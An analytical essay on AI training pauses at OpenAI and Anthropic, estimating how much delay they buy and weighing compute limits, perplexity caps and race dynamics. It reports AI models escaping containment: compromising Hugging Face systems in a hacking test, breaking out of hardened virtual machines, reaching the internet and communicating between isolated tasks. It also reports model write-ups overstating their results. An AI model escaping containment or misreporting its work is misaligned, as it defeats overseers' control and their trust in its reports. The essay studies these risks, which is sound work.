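OpenAI had already paused twice, both times after something went wrong. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts how the company's models escaped their isolated environment during an internal hacking test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts open models. OpenAI also found early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the two-week pause that followed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

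The second pause began on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for customers; the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
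| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Other work |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research |

Outsiders can't easily tell how much a pause changes. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the weeks of the pause on post-training anyway. Another replies that faking such a public commitment would probably provoke a whistleblower. Anthropic has also begun to admit evaluators with access like an employee's, who could check.

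### Why six weeks shrinks to two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) adds that the group thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect.

The project models AI progress as a feedback loop. In the version published at the end of 2025, a company's progress depends on its training compute and the efficiency of its software. Research raises that efficiency, and the speed of research depends on computing power for experiments, programming by people and AI, and skill at choosing which experiments to run. Each gain in efficiency takes more research than the last, but better AI models also do more of the research.

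Delaying one pretraining run leaves most of this loop working. Researchers can keep testing methods and improving the models they have, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they learn. Their main loss is that they get a better research tool six weeks late. As a much simpler version of the calculation, suppose research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. Then

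days lost = 42 × (1 − 1 ÷ *s*)

| Research speed with the new model, relative to the old | Days lost |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 14 |
| 2 | 21 |

The estimate of two to three days applies if a new model makes research 5–8% faster than its predecessor does. If each new model speeds up research by much more than that, the delay sets research back further. Stopping all research for six weeks would set it back the full 42 days.

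The median also does not reflect an unlikely but important case. If the delayed model would itself have been the first with some dangerous ability, the delay postpones that danger by nearly six weeks. If this case has a 10% chance and the danger is otherwise postponed by 2.5 days, the average postponement is about 6.5 days, while the median is still 2.5.

A waiting period like Anthropic's 14 days works differently, because it applies to every new model. Amodei wants a law that initially sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates the effect on two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

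| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60–90 in Lifland's estimates) | 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that companies observe the wait throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. During each wait, companies keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the next one, but the lost days add up over successive models. A wait also slows a company more as models become more useful for research, so the slowdown is greatest when progress is fastest.

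### How much AI speeds up AI research

The leading companies disagree about how much AI already speeds up their research. Anthropic reports the largest role for AI. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that month, and engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

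Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported.

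In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but the method was not new to them. In an earlier study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results.

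These findings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's figures mostly measure how much work AI does, while Epoch AI tested whether it can produce a valuable new idea. If AI does a share *p* of research work *k* times as fast as people would, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *k*)

Suppose writing code used to take a third of research time. Writing it 45 times as fast would speed up research by only 48%, because the rest of the work would take people as long as before. If AI instead did 26% of the work instantly, the speed-up would be 35%. Gains of that size could be hard to see in a steady trend, especially if ideas are getting harder to find.

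There are signs of a larger speed-up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published a graph of pretraining loss that shows remarkable acceleration over the past year or so, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). More computing power could explain part of the acceleration. The evidence probably supports a moderate speed-up that is growing. If so, a six-week delay would be worth somewhat more than two or three days, and waiting periods would be more valuable next year than now.

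### What a company does with the time

If safety researchers carry on as before, Anthropic's delay gives them two or three more days before dangerous capabilities arrive. Moving people to safety work achieves much more. Suppose a tenth of a company's researchers work on safety, and another fifth of the company's researchers join them for six weeks. Safety work then goes three times as fast, which adds the equivalent of 84 ordinary days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers this way.

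Safety work might be more productive later. If AI makes safety researchers five times as productive next year, a day of delay then is worth five now, so companies should save their longest delays until then. But some work, such as improving security and containment, has to come first, because later improvements can't recover stolen weights or undo a model's escape.

OpenAI did work of this kind during its pauses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how its strongest models attacked the new containment system and found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Finding such flaws before a training run is much better than finding them during one. The safeguards also slow research permanently, since monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. OpenAI's *Towards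 safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and says no frontier reinforcement learning should continue without structured evidence of safety.

There is far more disagreement about how much time alignment research needs. In an earlier essay, which Gould and Bostock quote, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. Lifland thinks the risk becomes very small only after many years of slower progress. On either view, a single six-week delay is too short to do much for alignment unless the company repeats it or uses the time to change how it works.

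A delay can also make later progress faster. If a company stops large training runs but keeps discovering better methods, it can use them all at once when the runs resume, and someone can steal them in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and expect almost any slowdown to create one. They argue that a delay is still worthwhile unless the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time. A company could also lift its limits gradually, or keep some of them permanently.

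### When one company delays alone

The main objection to one developer delaying alone is that a less careful one could take the lead. Anthropic used a similar argument. It had committed to pausing if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew the commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

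If a six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, it has less benefit but also takes less from Anthropic's lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates the objection about losing the lead with an 80% chance of a good outcome if a careful company builds the most powerful AI first, and 60% if anyone else does. If Anthropic and its nearest rival are equally likely to be ahead, by anything up to 90 days, a 2.5-day delay changes who gets there first 1.4% of the time. With the commenter's figures, that lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.28 percentage points.

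The same delay postpones the first arrival by only 1.25 days on average, because it has no effect when the rival is ahead. If an extra year would cut the risk by 10 points (another invented figure), those 1.25 days would cut it by 0.03 points. So a delay with no other benefits would slightly increase the overall risk. The gain and loss would balance if Anthropic were only about 2.5 points safer than its rival, instead of 20.

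Moving researchers to safety, as in the earlier example, can change this result. The extra 84 days of safety work cut the risk by 2.3 points if Anthropic gets there first, or by about 1.2 points on average. But moving a fifth of the staff also slows Anthropic's capability research by up to nine days, and then the gains and losses almost exactly cancel. If Anthropic publishes what it learns and its rivals use it, the safety work cuts the average risk by the full 2.3 points, and delaying alone is worthwhile. Whether rivals copy the safety work can therefore matter more than the length of the delay.

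Amodei expects rivals to adopt Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers, a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that by staying at the front, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster, and that its safety practices are still badly inadequate. He also notes that Amodei admits the strategy works to some extent for a company in second place, which weakens the case for protecting the lead at all costs.

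OpenAI has also lost time. Its two pauses add up to about 25 days, though they affected different work, so Anthropic's delay may not have changed the companies' relative positions much. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). One day's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to hurt the company much.

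### When every leading company delays

A joint delay doesn't hand the lead to an American rival, and it postpones the next advance whichever company is ahead. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that he later took staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information expects agreement to be difficult. OpenAI wants governments to help companies coordinate and monitor one another.

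If all the companies only delayed pretraining, each would still lose just a few days of progress. They also need a limit that others can check. Pachocki suggests a shared one based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^*L*

where *L* is the average loss per token. A lower score means better predictions, so companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models better. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but point out that a company could cheat. A very capable model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives no chance at all to text that contains one. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Post-training could also continue below the limit, and they think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to produce a superhuman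 AI researcher that way.

### Moving computing power out of capability research

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. The company can use the rest for customers or safety research. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), capability research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%, and the share serving customers rises to 51%.

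Their scheme for checking this has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. The log also links a research job to any AI agent that started it.
2. People and AI models classify each job by whether it improves capabilities. The company converts different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent of an Nvidia H100, and estimates how much capacity is idle.
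3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says don't improve capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The scheme counts training on customers' conversations as capability research, because otherwise a company could present some of its research as commercial work. It also counts safety projects that make models more capable, and these are the hardest cases to judge. A company might also run forbidden work on someone else's chips.

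Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version would withstand serious attempts to cheat. With additional safeguards, they estimate that auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total computing power, a company that reports using 20% might be using 26%. This is accurate enough to confirm a cut from 66% to 20%, but not one from 66% to 62%.

Cutting research from 66% to 20% of computing power would slow it far more than delaying pretraining would. If research speed is proportional to computing power, six weeks of this cut would set research back 29 days. If research speed rises only with the square root of computing power, the setback would be 19 days.

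| Six-week measure | Progress lost at each participating company |
|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run | 2–3 days |
| Cut capability research from 66% to 20% of computing power | 19–29 days |
| The same cut, with cheating up to the 6% error | 16–25 days |

Companies could earn some revenue from the computing power they move from capability research to serving customers. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because it was short of capacity, so at least one company had unmet demand. But the overhang would be large, because a company could return its chips to capability research almost at once. The limit would therefore need lasting enforcement, and Dean and Larsen want legal liability for false disclosures.

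Foreign developers are the main obstacle to a long joint delay by American companies. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and common public tests show a lead of three to five months. Either lead is enough for a delay of several weeks, but not for the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, unless Chinese developers also slow down. They probably would to some extent. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that weaker American models would leave Chinese companies with less to distil or steal. Mowshowitz adds that export controls can slow them too.

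This explains much of the disagreement between Amodei and the AI Futures Project. Amodei wants to slow down at home, keep export controls and seek coordination with China. Lifland thinks the necessary delay is so much longer than the American lead that an agreement with China is probably essential. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that the United States is serious. If Beijing still insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

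### Who should want a delay

Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI with human feedback, said in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Someone who shares that view has good reason to want more time, but could still find Anthropic's delay almost worthless because it provides so little time. In the invented example above, the delay even raises the risk by about 0.24 points if no staff are moved to safety work.

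That person could support the delay as a step towards a joint one. If a joint slowdown gave safety researchers an extra year and cut the risk by 10 percentage points, Anthropic's delay would need to raise the chance of that slowdown by only 2.4 percentage points to make up for the added risk. Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on slowing automated AI development, so there is at least some demand for a joint slowdown. A company that has already delayed its own training is also more credible when it asks rivals to do the same. However, politicians might treat voluntary delays as proof that no law is needed.

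Someone who thinks takeover is very unlikely can still support the delay as a way to protect the weights. Suppose a theft would wipe out a four-month lead over China, and each month of lead is worth $20 billion. If delaying a leading model costs $1 billion a month, six weeks costs about $1.4 billion, and the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by at least 1.7 percentage points. That depends on whether Anthropic can finish the security work before the new weights exist, not on the two or three days.
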